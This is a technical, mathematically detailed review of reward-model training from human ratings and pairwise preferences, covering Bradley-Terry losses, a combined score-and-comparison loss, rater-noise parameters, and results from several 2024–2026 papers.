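| 1 | −0.80 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The comparisons alone would give $\theta=0.77$. With both kinds of data, the sign of $\theta$ changes when the assumed noise has a standard deviation of about 1.47. A learner that assumes a standard deviation of 1 would prefer short answers, and one that assumes 2 would prefer long ones from the same data.

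At a standard deviation of 1, $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ have opposite signs, which means that in the fitted model the rater likes length but length lowers the true reward. The two values differ by 0.59, slightly more than the typical rater error of $1/\lambda=0.5$, so the model attributes much of the conflict to ordinary rater error. Plain Bradley-Terry training cannot produce this result.

### Data without scores

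With no scores, the sum of squared errors is empty, so $v$ disappears from the loss. $\theta$ then depends only on the rater's parameters and the prior, as in the trajectory version.

Most language-model preference data is of this kind, including the training examples in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). Cost is one reason. *PaTaRM* (2025) calls absolute labels expensive and avoids them by using only pairs to train a model that rates single responses. The training aims to give chosen responses higher average ratings than rejected ones.

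Without numerical scores, developers who need a zero point have to choose one. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for language models that call software tools, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss to keep rewards centred on zero. Zero then marks roughly the middle of the training responses, even if they are all good or all bad.

### Ratings and comparisons in language models

Some datasets have both numerical scores and preference comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one that researchers at NVIDIA built to compare the two kinds of training on equal terms. Annotators rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The dataset had 7,118 pairs after the researchers removed those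 on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference overall.

The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so the comparisons contained finer distinctions than a five-point scale can record. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also got relatively poor Bradley-Terry models when they used comparisons computed from rating differences.

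Several reward models, all trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The model trained on helpfulness ratings with squared error reached 93.0% accuracy. The best model trained only on comparisons, which gave more weight to stronger preferences, reached 92.7%. Training the ratings model further on comparisons, with the same weighting, raised its accuracy to 93.7%, and extrapolating the change in the network's weights raised it to 94.1%.

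This is modest evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other. The gain from 93.0% to 93.7% is about 20 test pairs, and it appeared only with the strength weighting. Applying the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to the same ratings model lowered accuracy to 92.7%. RewardBench tests only the order of two responses, so it doesn't measure whether the zero point or unit is correct.

Those were lost in the second stage, which had no squared-error term to preserve them. The ratings model's outputs were typically between 0 and 4, with 3 meaning mostly helpful, while the final model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to discard everything below a fixed score, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

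Training on both kinds of data at once is closer to the combined loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, used a language model that turns a prompt and response into a feature vector $f$, with two linear output layers on top. The preference layer $w_S$ gives one reward and the ratings layer $w_M$ predicts a vector of attribute ratings $\mathbf r$. The loss is

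$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f_{\text{chosen}}-f_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]+\mathbb E\,\lVert w_M^\top f-\mathbf r\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over the comparisons in the first part and over the rated responses in the second.

The layers resemble $\vartheta$ and $\theta$ in that one learns from choices and the other from scores, but no coupling term connects them. If the features were fixed, the loss would split into two separate problems, and neither kind of data would help the other. The two kinds of data help each other only because both parts of the loss train the network that produces $f$. In the combined loss of Agnihotri and colleagues, the features are fixed, and the coupling term lets each kind of data affect what is learned from the other.

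Zhang and colleagues found that joint training improved both layers' scores on RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 40,000 comparisons and about 20,000 rated responses from HelpSteer2, the preference layer scored 71.0, compared with 64.2 for plain Bradley-Terry training. With 400,000 comparisons and a larger set of ratings written by GPT models, the preference layer scored 72.8 and plain Bradley-Terry training scored 68.2. The ratings layer gained more. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the smaller datasets, joint training raised its score from 66.0 to 79.9.

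Their main result is that a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one, 89.0 to 88.8. Both learned from the same ratings, but the smaller model also had 40,000 comparisons and an extra network, trained on comparisons, that decided how much each attribute should count. With the same base model and data, a plain average of the attributes scored only 79.9, so the extra network accounts for much of the result. A plain average rewards verbosity as much as correctness, which may be why replacing it helped so much.

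They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. When a policy was trained against the plain Bradley-Terry model, its answers became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. When it was trained against the jointly trained preference layer, all five attributes improved. This would fit the idea that ratings correct a bias towards length, but the attribute measurements came from the joint model's own ratings layer. Joint training also did better when a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the results. GPT-4o preferred answers from the policy trained with the joint model 75.7% of the time and answers from the policy trained with the plain model 23.8% of the time.

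### Where the weights come from

Of these methods, only the loss of Agnihotri and colleagues takes its weights from a probability model, and they assume the noise variance rather than estimating it. Wang and colleagues train first on ratings and then on comparisons, so they set no explicit weight between the two. How much the final model retains from the ratings depends on settings such as the learning rate of the second stage, which they tuned.

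Zhang and colleagues give both parts of their loss a weight of 1 by default. In their theoretical analysis, they assume a noise variance for each kind of label and weight each kind by the inverse of its variance, as the normal likelihood requires, but the loss they train with omits these variances.

A tuned weight still implies a noise level. A likelihood sums over all the data, while their loss averages over each dataset separately, so for $N$ comparisons and $m$ rated responses, a weight $w$ on the average squared error matches a noise variance of $v=m/(2wN)$. With 20,000 rated responses and 40,000 comparisons, the default $w=1$ gives $v=0.25$, or a standard deviation of half a point if the ratings stay on their 0–4 scale. That much noise is plausible for an average of several people's ratings.

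They also tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 10, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5, 1.6 and 0.16 points. At 0.1 and 1, both layers beat their separately trained counterparts. The ratings layer fell slightly behind at 0.01, where the implied noise is wider than the whole rating scale, and the preference layer did at 10, where the noise is much smaller than one point. The method therefore tolerates a fairly wide range of assumed noise. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per response, so the spread of their ratings could have provided an estimate of $v$ without tuning.

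## The preference-likelihood term: how choices are modelled

Comparisons enter the combined loss through the term

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big),$$

where $x_n$ is the feature vector of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The formula is the plain Bradley-Terry loss, but it contains the rater's parameters $\vartheta$ where standard training has the reward parameters $\theta$. Minimising this term alone therefore estimates what the rater thinks is good, mistakes included.

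### How β changes the pull of a choice

Write $g=x^\top\vartheta$ for the rater's reward gap between the two outputs. As noted earlier, one comparison pulls $\vartheta$ along $x$ with strength $\beta(1-p)$, where $p=\sigma(\beta g)$. Suppose that under the current estimate one output is 0.5 better than the other. At $\beta=0$ neither choice has any pull. For other values of $\beta$:

| β | Chance of picking the better output | Pull if the rater picks the worse one | Pull if the rater picks the better one |
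|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 4.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 9.93 | 0.07 |

The two pulls act in opposite directions, and their ratio is $e^{0.5\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, five expected choices balance about three surprising ones. At $\beta=10$, it takes 148 expected choices to balance a single surprising one. Assuming too high a $\beta$ therefore lets a few careless choices outweigh many sound ones.

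A comparison determines $\vartheta$ more precisely when its loss has higher curvature. Along a feature difference of length 1, the curvature is $\beta^2p(1-p)$. When the two outputs are tied, this is 0.25 for $\beta=1$ and 25 for $\beta=10$. When they differ in reward by 1, it is 0.20 for $\beta=1$ but only 0.0045 for $\beta=10$. A very deliberate rater gives precise information about near ties but almost none about the size of a large gap, because they would pick the better output whatever the gap's exact size.

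### Comparisons fix only the product

Choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ and the reward gap only through their product, so substituting $w=\beta\vartheta$ removes $\beta$ from the preference term, which becomes $\sum_n\ln(1+e^{-x_n^\top w})$.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives an example in which label quality depends on both the annotator and the answers. Two answers to a prompt have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. The annotator picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\beta\times\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards and $\beta$ is higher for better annotators. The share of correct labels depends only on $\beta s$, and rises from 67.5% when $\beta s=1$ to 77.8% when $\beta s=2$. A developer can therefore improve the labels by finding better annotators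 or by generating more varied answers, but can't tell from the share of correct labels which of the two changed.

Scores help to separate $\beta$ from $\vartheta$, but the trajectory version has none. With $\mu_0=0$ and $\Sigma_0=I$, eliminating $\theta$ and substituting $w$ gives

$$\sum_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{-x_n^\top w}\big)+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\beta^2(1+1/\lambda^2)}.$$

Here $\beta$ affects only the strength of an ordinary L2 penalty, so assuming a more deliberate rater has the same effect as penalising large weights less.

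This also shows why minimising over $\beta$ as well fails. For any fixed $w$, the penalty shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows. Suppose there is one feature, $\lambda$ is very large, and eight of ten comparisons favour the output with one unit more of the feature. The lowest loss is 5.62 at $\beta=1$, with $\vartheta=0.90$, and 5.10 at $\beta=3$, with $\vartheta=0.43$. It approaches 5.00 as $\beta$ goes to infinity and $\vartheta$ to zero, so no finite $\beta$ minimises the loss.

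Scores can prevent this runaway, but they don't remove the non-convexity shown earlier for a single comparison. At $\vartheta=0$, every choice has probability 0.5 for any $\beta$, so the second derivative in $\beta$ is zero. The mixed derivative in $\beta$ and $\vartheta$ is $-\tfrac12\sum_nx_n$, which is usually not zero. A convex function cannot have this combination of derivatives. Scores and priors on $\theta$ or $\vartheta$ add no curvature in $\beta$, so they don't change this.

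The loss is still convex in $\beta$ alone and in $(\theta,\vartheta)$ alone. An optimiser could alternate between the two, although it might stop at a local minimum. Agnihotri and colleagues instead estimate $\beta$ first and then hold it fixed.

### Two ways to estimate β

Agnihotri and colleagues describe two estimators of $\beta$ in the bandit paper and repeat them in Appendix A.4.1 of the 2026 paper. One is maximum likelihood, which chooses the $\beta$ that makes the offline choices most probable. The appendix covers this method in one line and cites imitation-learning research that estimates the expertise of the people whose behaviour a system copies.

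Neither paper specifies which $\vartheta$ to use in this step, although the choices alone determine only $\beta\vartheta$. One could fit $w$ by logistic regression and estimate $\beta$ by dividing the length of $w$ by a typical length of $\vartheta$ under the prior, but the estimate would be rough. With a standard normal prior on four features and a well-informed rater, the length of $\vartheta$ lies between 0.84 and 3.08 with probability 90%. If $w$ has length 20, this range corresponds to values of $\beta$ from about 6.5 to 24. More comparisons would give a better estimate of $w$ but would not narrow this range. If some $\vartheta$ ranks every pair the way the rater did, the likelihood keeps rising as $w$ grows, so the estimate of $w$ is infinite.

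The other estimator is $\hat\beta=c/H$, where $c$ is a constant that the developer picks and $H$ is the entropy of the outputs in the offline dataset. If output $i$ has frequency $q_i$, then $H=-\sum_iq_i\ln q_i$, which is largest when all outputs are equally common. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that a less deliberate rater produces more uniform counts and so a higher entropy.

This argument conflicts with their bandit model, which draws both outputs of a pair from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on $\beta$. Their experiments draw uniformly from ten outputs, so the entropy of a large dataset is about $\ln10=2.30$ for any rater. Counting only the chosen outputs would help little. Even for a rater who always picks the better output, the entropy is 2.11, so the estimate of $\beta$ would be only 9% higher than for a rater who flips a coin. The formula is better suited to demonstrations,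 where an expert picks from all ten outputs and the entropy can fall to zero.

The explanation in the 2026 paper refers to "net" counts, which are appearances in chosen trajectories minus appearances in rejected ones. These counts depend on $\beta$, but they can be negative, so converting them to a distribution requires a further step that the appendix does not give.

In the bandit paper, Agnihotri and colleagues tested both estimators with a very well-informed rater ($\lambda=10^4$), so that errors in $\beta$ would matter most. With an estimated $\beta$, the learner did worse than with the true $\beta$ but better than a learner that ignored the comparisons. This shows that comparisons can help even when $\beta$ is only roughly estimated. The result is weak evidence for the entropy formula, because a well-chosen $c$ could produce a reasonable $\beta$ regardless of $H$.

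Agnihotri and colleagues extend the loss to several raters by giving each one separate values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, with separate preference and coupling terms. If the raters have nearly the same $\vartheta$, we can estimate the ratios between their $\beta$ values from the comparisons. A rater whose choices fit the shared ranking less closely gets a lower $\beta$ and less weight. The common scale of the $\beta$ values still has to come from scores or the prior.

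### Where the logistic curve comes from

So far, the randomness has come from a single annotator who might answer the same question differently on another day. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from differences between annotators. They assume that each annotator is perfectly consistent and picks the answer for which the reward plus a personal bias is higher. If the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer the first answer is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. One round of labelling would produce the same data under both accounts, but asking the same annotator again could produce a different answer only under the first.

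If the bias difference is normally distributed, the choice probability becomes $\Phi(r_1-r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model, due to Thurstone (1927), is hard to distinguish from Bradley-Terry for moderate gaps once we rescale the gaps by a factor of about 1.7. But a very surprising choice with a Bradley-Terry loss of 10 has a Thurstone loss of about 20. For such choices, the gradient of the Thurstone loss keeps growing with the gap, while the Bradley-Terry gradient levels off, so the Thurstone loss is more sensitive to wrong clicks.

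Agnihotri and colleagues' rater model contains both kinds of error. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the rater always picks the output they rate higher, so all mistakes come from the normal error in $\vartheta$. Across many such raters, each with their own $\vartheta$, the share who make a given choice is $\Phi(\lambda x^\top\theta/\lVert x\rVert)$, which is a Thurstone model. Asking one rater more questions averages out the errors due to $\beta$, but not those due to $\lambda$.

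### Regret in place of reward

All these models assume that raters compare total rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people instead compare regret, meaning how much worse a piece of behaviour was than the best available behaviour.

Suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so Bradley-Terry gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. After the first clip the robot needs seven more steps, for a total of ten, so the clip's regret is 0. After the second it needs 13 more, for a total of 16, which is six more than the minimum, so the clip's regret is 6. With $\beta=1$, a rater who compares regret picks the first clip with probability $\sigma(6)\approx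 0.998$.

The loss uses the difference in regret in place of $x^\top\vartheta$. Regret depends on the best achievable reward from each state, and therefore on the best policy for the current $\vartheta$, so each update requires solving a planning problem. The difference in regret is also not linear in $\vartheta$, so the loss is generally not convex.

The change makes no difference for two answers to the same prompt, because the best possible answer is the same for both and cancels. It also makes no difference for complete episodes that start in the same state, if actions have predictable results. It does matter for short clips like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and when results depend on chance, since a sensible action with an unlucky result has low reward but no regret.

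### Disagreement and strength of preference

When several annotators label the same pair, a developer can keep their disagreement by using a soft label. If a share $q$ of them prefer output A, the loss for the pair is

$$-q\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the reward gap. This is the average Bradley-Terry loss over their votes. Its minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, so an 8–2 split gives $\Delta=\ln4\approx1.39$. The plain loss on the majority's choice alone would keep pushing the gap up without limit. Christiano and colleagues' treatment of ties is the case $q=0.5$.

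Averaging the votes also discards their number, even though ten annotators provide stronger evidence than two. A Bayesian loss should sum the votes so that more votes give the likelihood more weight relative to the prior. If the annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a shared $\vartheta$ describes only an average taste, and separate parameters for each annotator would fit better.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer an output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a comparison method that multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two responses are in quality. Wang and colleagues' strength-weighted loss works the same way. Giving a comparison a weight of 10 has the same effect on the likelihood as observing ten independent comparisons with the same outcome.

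Another option is to put the margin $m$ inside the logistic function, $-\ln\sigma(\Delta-m)$. At $m=3$ and $\Delta=1$, the gradients with respect to $\Delta$ have similar magnitudes, 0.81 for the weighted loss and 0.88 for the inside margin. At $\Delta=4$, they are 0.05 and 0.27. An inside margin therefore keeps widening the reward gap long after the model ranks the pair correctly, while a weight mainly speeds up the correction of wrong rankings.

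### A distribution of ratings for each output

The ordinal probabilistic reward model, the main proposal of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, represents quality by a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9. A language model reads a prompt and one response, and the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as its next token, rescaled to add up to one, form the distribution. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses. The probability of the observed choice is

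$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j),$$

and training minimises $-\ln P$. For example, suppose the chosen response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the rejected one gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so $P=0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$ and the loss is 0.22.

Moving a small amount of the chosen response's probability from rating $k$ to $k+1$ raises $P$ in proportion to $p_r(k)$. Training therefore pushes the two responses' rating distributions apart only while they overlap. The reward used after training is the average rating, which lies between 1 and 9, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards can grow without limit.

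As a model of choice, the formula is flawed because it counts equal ratings against the chosen response. If both distributions are uniform, each response beats the other with probability 0.44, and they tie with probability 0.11. If the model assigns all its probability to a rating of 7 for both responses, the observed choice has probability zero and the loss is infinite. For raters who have to choose, splitting the probability of a tie equally between the two responses would fix this.

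The paper proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a continuous version of the model, under three assumptions about the difference between the two quality scores:

- The difference follows a logistic distribution.
- Its mean is the difference between two fixed rewards.
- Its scale parameter is 1.

The difference between two independent Gumbel-distributed scores of equal scale follows a logistic distribution. If that scale is $s$, the choice probability is $\sigma\big((r_c-r_r)/s\big)$, so $\beta=1/s$. A deliberate rater is therefore one whose impressions of quality vary little. The continuous model limits scores to a bounded interval, but a logistic difference is unbounded, so the proof relies on an unstated switch to the whole number line. The result also doesn't apply to the nine-rating version that the researchers trained.

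The cleanest test of the new likelihood replaced it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. A comparison on role-play conversations, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 test questions, shows where the gains come from:

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
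| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by quality difference | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal model | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The basic ordinal model performs about as well as weighted Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't need each response to be labelled good, normal or bad, as the weights do. The model in the last row uses these labels to push probability towards ratings of 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. It performs better still, and the labels give it an absolute scale, much as scores do in the combined loss.

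### Classification in place of comparison

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model requires a choice probability. When a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. Replacing every reward $r$ with $r^3$, for example, would not change which answer is kept. They call this requirement *order consistency*, meaning that the learned reward must rank any two outputs in the same order as the true reward.

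Developers never observe the true order of two responses, so Sun and colleagues aim for agreement with the annotators. They assume that an annotator is right at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the responses is larger. If so, the best prediction of an annotator's choice is also the correct order, which is a good argument for their aim. Their formal guarantee for imperfect models is much weaker. If a model agrees with 99% of the annotations, the most the bound can guarantee is that 60% of its orderings are correct. In their experiments, annotators were wrong 5% to 38% of the time, so no model could be expected to agree with 99% of new annotations.

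Their alternative is to drop the pairing and train an ordinary classifier. Every chosen response becomes an example of "win" and every rejected one an example of "loss". With $s$ for the classifier's output before the logistic function, the usual classification loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(s(\text{chosen})\big)-\ln\big(1-\sigma(s(\text{rejected}))\big).$$

After training, $s$ serves as the reward. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss changes if we add a constant to every reward. If the chosen and rejected responses have rewards of 2 and 1, it is 1.44, and adding 5 to both rewards raises it to 6.00. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 in both cases. A reward of zero now means that a response wins half its comparisons. Rewards still depend on which responses were compared, so a good response that is always compared with better ones gets a negative reward.

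The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs, using two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with choice probability $\sigma(\beta\times\text{gap})$ and $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10. Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each prompt and response. They then used each reward model to select the best of 500 responses and scored the selected response with the annotating model.

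Classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. At $\beta=1$, classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They can also use methods other than neural networks, such as the decision-tree method LightGBM.

The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong choice model can't explain why Bradley-Terry training did worse than the classifier with noisy labels. A more likely reason is that the classifier overfits noise less, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. They also provide little evidence about human annotators with systematic biases, since the simulated ones made only random errors.

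Sun and colleagues also had simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, because comparing across prompts then widened the quality gaps between the compared responses and reduced labelling errors. Human annotators would find it strange to decide whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice, for example, and their answers might be less reliable than those in the simulation.

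The classification loss cannot simply replace the preference term in the combined loss. The coupling term penalises the squared distance between $\theta$ and $\vartheta$, so $\vartheta$ has to be in the same unit as the scores. Order consistency allows any order-preserving change to the reward scale, so a classifier could rank every output correctly and still pull $\theta$ towards rewards of the wrong size.

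## The prior terms: what is assumed before the data, and how far the rater is trusted

Two parts of the combined loss contain no data:

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2.$$

The first part, which comes from the prior on the reward parameters, penalises their distance from a fixed point $\mu_0$ that the developer picks before seeing any data. The second part, the coupling term, penalises the distance between two unknowns. Its $\lambda$ represents how much the developer trusts the rater.

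### The prior on the reward parameters

If $\Sigma_0$ is diagonal with variances $s_j^2$, the prior penalty is $\sum_j(\theta_j-\mu_{0,j})^2/(2s_j^2)$. With $\mu_0=0$ and equal variances, this is an ordinary L2 penalty. The general form lets a developer choose a separate prior mean and variance for each weight. Suppose the features are correctness and length in hundreds of words, $\mu_0=(2,0)$, and the prior standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. Moving the correctness weight from 2 to 1 then adds 2 to the penalty, while moving the length weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.5.

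In the 2026 paper, Agnihotri and colleagues fully specify the prior for an image-generation experiment. Each trajectory is a chain of 50 steps that turns random noise into an image. Each step has three features: how well the finished image matches the prompt, the size of the noise the network predicts, and the step's position in the chain, from 0.02 to 1. Each feature's weight has a prior mean of zero. The prior variance of each of the first two weights is the variance of its feature across 10,000 random chains. The third weight has a prior variance of 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

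This recipe is sensitive to the units of the features. If we multiply a feature by ten, its weight should shrink by a factor of ten to leave rewards unchanged. The recipe instead makes the weight's prior standard deviation ten times larger, so the range of plausible rewards under the prior becomes a hundred times wider. A safer choice is to rescale every feature to the same spread, then use equal variances.

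The third feature's values add up to 25.5 in every chain, so it cancels in every comparison. Its weight therefore stays at the prior mean, as the constant baseline discussed earlier does.

### One-sided data

When one output wins every comparison, the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum. The combined loss has one only because it includes both penalties. The comparison loss depends only on $\vartheta$ and the prior applies only to $\theta$, so without the coupling term $\vartheta$ would grow without limit while $\theta$ stayed at $\mu_0$. If the prior were removed instead, both would grow together, because the coupling term penalises only the difference between them.

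With one feature, $\mu_0=0$, $\Sigma_0=1$ and $\beta=1$, suppose the output with one more unit of the feature wins all $n$ comparisons and there are no scores. At the minimum,

$$\vartheta=\Big(1+\frac1{\lambda^2}\Big)\,n\,\big(1-\sigma(\vartheta)\big),\qquad \theta=\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}\,\vartheta.$$

For $\lambda=2$, this gives:

| Wins out of $n$ | $\vartheta$ | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
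| 4 of 4 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 40 of 40 | 2.82 | 2.25 |
| 400 of 400 | 4.67 | 3.73 |

The estimates keep growing, but a hundred times as many wins only quadruple them. The width of the prior matters more. If its standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, four wins give $\theta=4.47$, and the fitted model gives a 99% probability that the rater would repeat the choice. With one-sided data, a very wide prior produces extreme estimates from very little evidence, even though it may look cautious.

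### What more comparisons cannot settle

Suppose a developer has no scores but can buy unlimited comparisons from one rater, with known $\beta$ and pairs that differ in every feature. The comparisons eventually reveal $\vartheta$ exactly. The posterior of $\theta$ is then normal with covariance

$$\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\lambda^2I\big)^{-1}.$$

This formula does not include the number of comparisons, so with one feature, $\Sigma_0=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the variance is 1/5 and the standard deviation is about 0.45 no matter how many labels the developer buys.

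The limit arises because more answers average out careless choices but not the rater's error $\vartheta-\theta$. For example, a rater who overrates length by 0.5 does so in every comparison.

We can estimate how quickly the limit sets in. For $\beta=1$ and near-tied pairs one unit apart, $N$ comparisons measure $\vartheta$ with a variance of about $4/N$. They therefore measure $\theta$ with a variance of about $4/N+1/\lambda^2$. Combining this with the prior gives:

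| Comparisons | Standard deviation of $\theta$ for $\lambda=2$ | The same if we assume a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0 |

After 100 comparisons, further labels are nearly worthless to a developer who believes $\lambda=2$. A developer who assumes a perfect rater would keep buying them and become more certain of the rater's opinion. The difference can affect decisions, because even if the comparisons show that the rater's weight on length is exactly 0.5, the first developer estimates $\theta$ at 0.4, with a 19% chance that the true weight is negative.

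Other kinds of data do reduce this uncertainty. Five scores with unit noise, for outputs with feature value 1, would lower the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.32. Unlimited comparisons from a second rater with independent errors would instead lower it to 0.33.

In the idealised version of the bandit algorithm, Agnihotri and colleagues give $\vartheta$ the distribution $\mathcal N(\theta,I/\lambda^2)$ again after each update. After many comparisons $\vartheta$ is almost known, so resetting its distribution to a spread of $1/\lambda$ around $\theta$ discards what the comparisons revealed. The combined loss avoids this because the preference term and the coupling term both act on the same $\vartheta$.

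### What the coupling term assumes about the rater's mistakes

Using a single $\lambda$ assumes that the rater's errors have the same typical size for every feature, are independent across features and are as likely to be positive as negative. The first assumption depends on the features' units. If length is measured in hundreds of words, $\lambda=2$ implies a typical error of 0.5 per hundred words. If the developer switches to measuring length in single words and keeps $\lambda=2$, the typical error becomes 0.5 per word, or 50 per hundred words.

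Real raters are probably more reliable about some features than others. A developer can express this by replacing $\lambda^2I$ with a diagonal matrix that has a smaller entry for each feature raters tend to misjudge. If the direction of the bias is also known, the penalty can be centred on it:

$$\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\vartheta-\theta-b\rVert^2,$$

where $b$ is the expected error. In the example with $\vartheta=0.5$ for length, expecting raters to overrate length by $b=0.3$ lowers the estimate of $\theta$ from 0.4 to 0.16. Both changes keep the loss convex. They also require the developer to know something about the raters that comparisons alone cannot show.

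### Why the loss cannot learn λ

An optimiser cannot find $\lambda$ by minimising the same loss, because when $\vartheta=\theta$ the term $-d\ln\lambda$ lets the loss fall without limit as $\lambda$ grows. The term comes from the normalising factor $(\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi})^d$, which makes the rater's distribution integrate to one. A larger $\lambda$ makes that distribution narrower and its peak higher.

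The earlier example in which scores and comparisons disagree shows how badly this can go. A user gave four answers a score of −1, while a rater chose the longer answer in eight pairs out of ten. With unit score noise, and with $-\ln\lambda$ included, the lowest loss at several values of $\lambda$ is:

| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | $\vartheta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.68 | 1.06 | 6.58 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 7.19 |
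| 10 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 6.51 |
| 1,000 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 1.96 |

The loss has a local minimum near $\lambda=0.57$, so an optimiser that starts from a low value could stop at a plausible answer. But the loss is lower at $\lambda=10$ and falls by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase after that. The user and the rater clearly disagree, yet the loss is lowest under the assumption that the rater is perfectly informed.

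In the appendices of both papers, Agnihotri and colleagues print the normalising factor with the wrong sign. This is harmless while $\lambda$ is fixed, but minimising the printed version over $\lambda$ would produce the opposite failure, in which $\lambda$ goes to zero and the model treats the rater as knowing nothing.

The failure comes from optimizing $\vartheta$ and $\lambda$ together. Averaging over $\vartheta$ before choosing $\lambda$ prevents it, because values of $\vartheta$ very close to $\theta$ then count only in proportion to the small volume they occupy.

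### Setting λ in practice

Agnihotri and colleagues do not try to learn $\lambda$. In the 2026 paper, they call it "not quite 'estimable'" from one rater. They argue that even if we knew both $\theta$ and $\vartheta$, we would have only one pair, so the variance of the estimate could be infinite.

That is right for one or two features but too pessimistic for many. The model assumes that errors have the same typical size in every coordinate, so each coordinate gives a separate observation of that size, and the natural estimate is $\hat\lambda=\sqrt d/\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert$. With four features, this estimate falls between 0.65 and 2.4 times the true value 90% of the time. With 100 features, the range is 0.90 to 1.13. The larger obstacle is that the developer doesn't know $\theta$, which the exercise is meant to find.

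A developer could get around this with a calibration task, in which the rater compares outputs whose rewards are well established, for example from many careful scores. Fitting $\vartheta$ to the rater's choices and comparing it with the known $\theta$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$. This estimate applies to the real task only if the rater is about as reliable there.

A prior on $\lambda$ also prevents the runaway if it penalises large values strongly enough. Adding $b\lambda^2$ to the loss, for some $b>0$, gives $\lambda^2=d/(2b+\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2)$ at the minimum, which cannot exceed $d/(2b)$. The loss still favours $\vartheta=\theta$, so $\lambda^2$ can end up close to this cap, which the developer set by choosing $b$.

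Agnihotri and colleagues instead fix $\lambda$ and argue that its exact value matters little. In both papers, they generated comparisons with a true $\lambda$ of 1,000 and gave the learner other values. Performance fell as the error in $\lambda$ grew, but the learner still beat the baselines.

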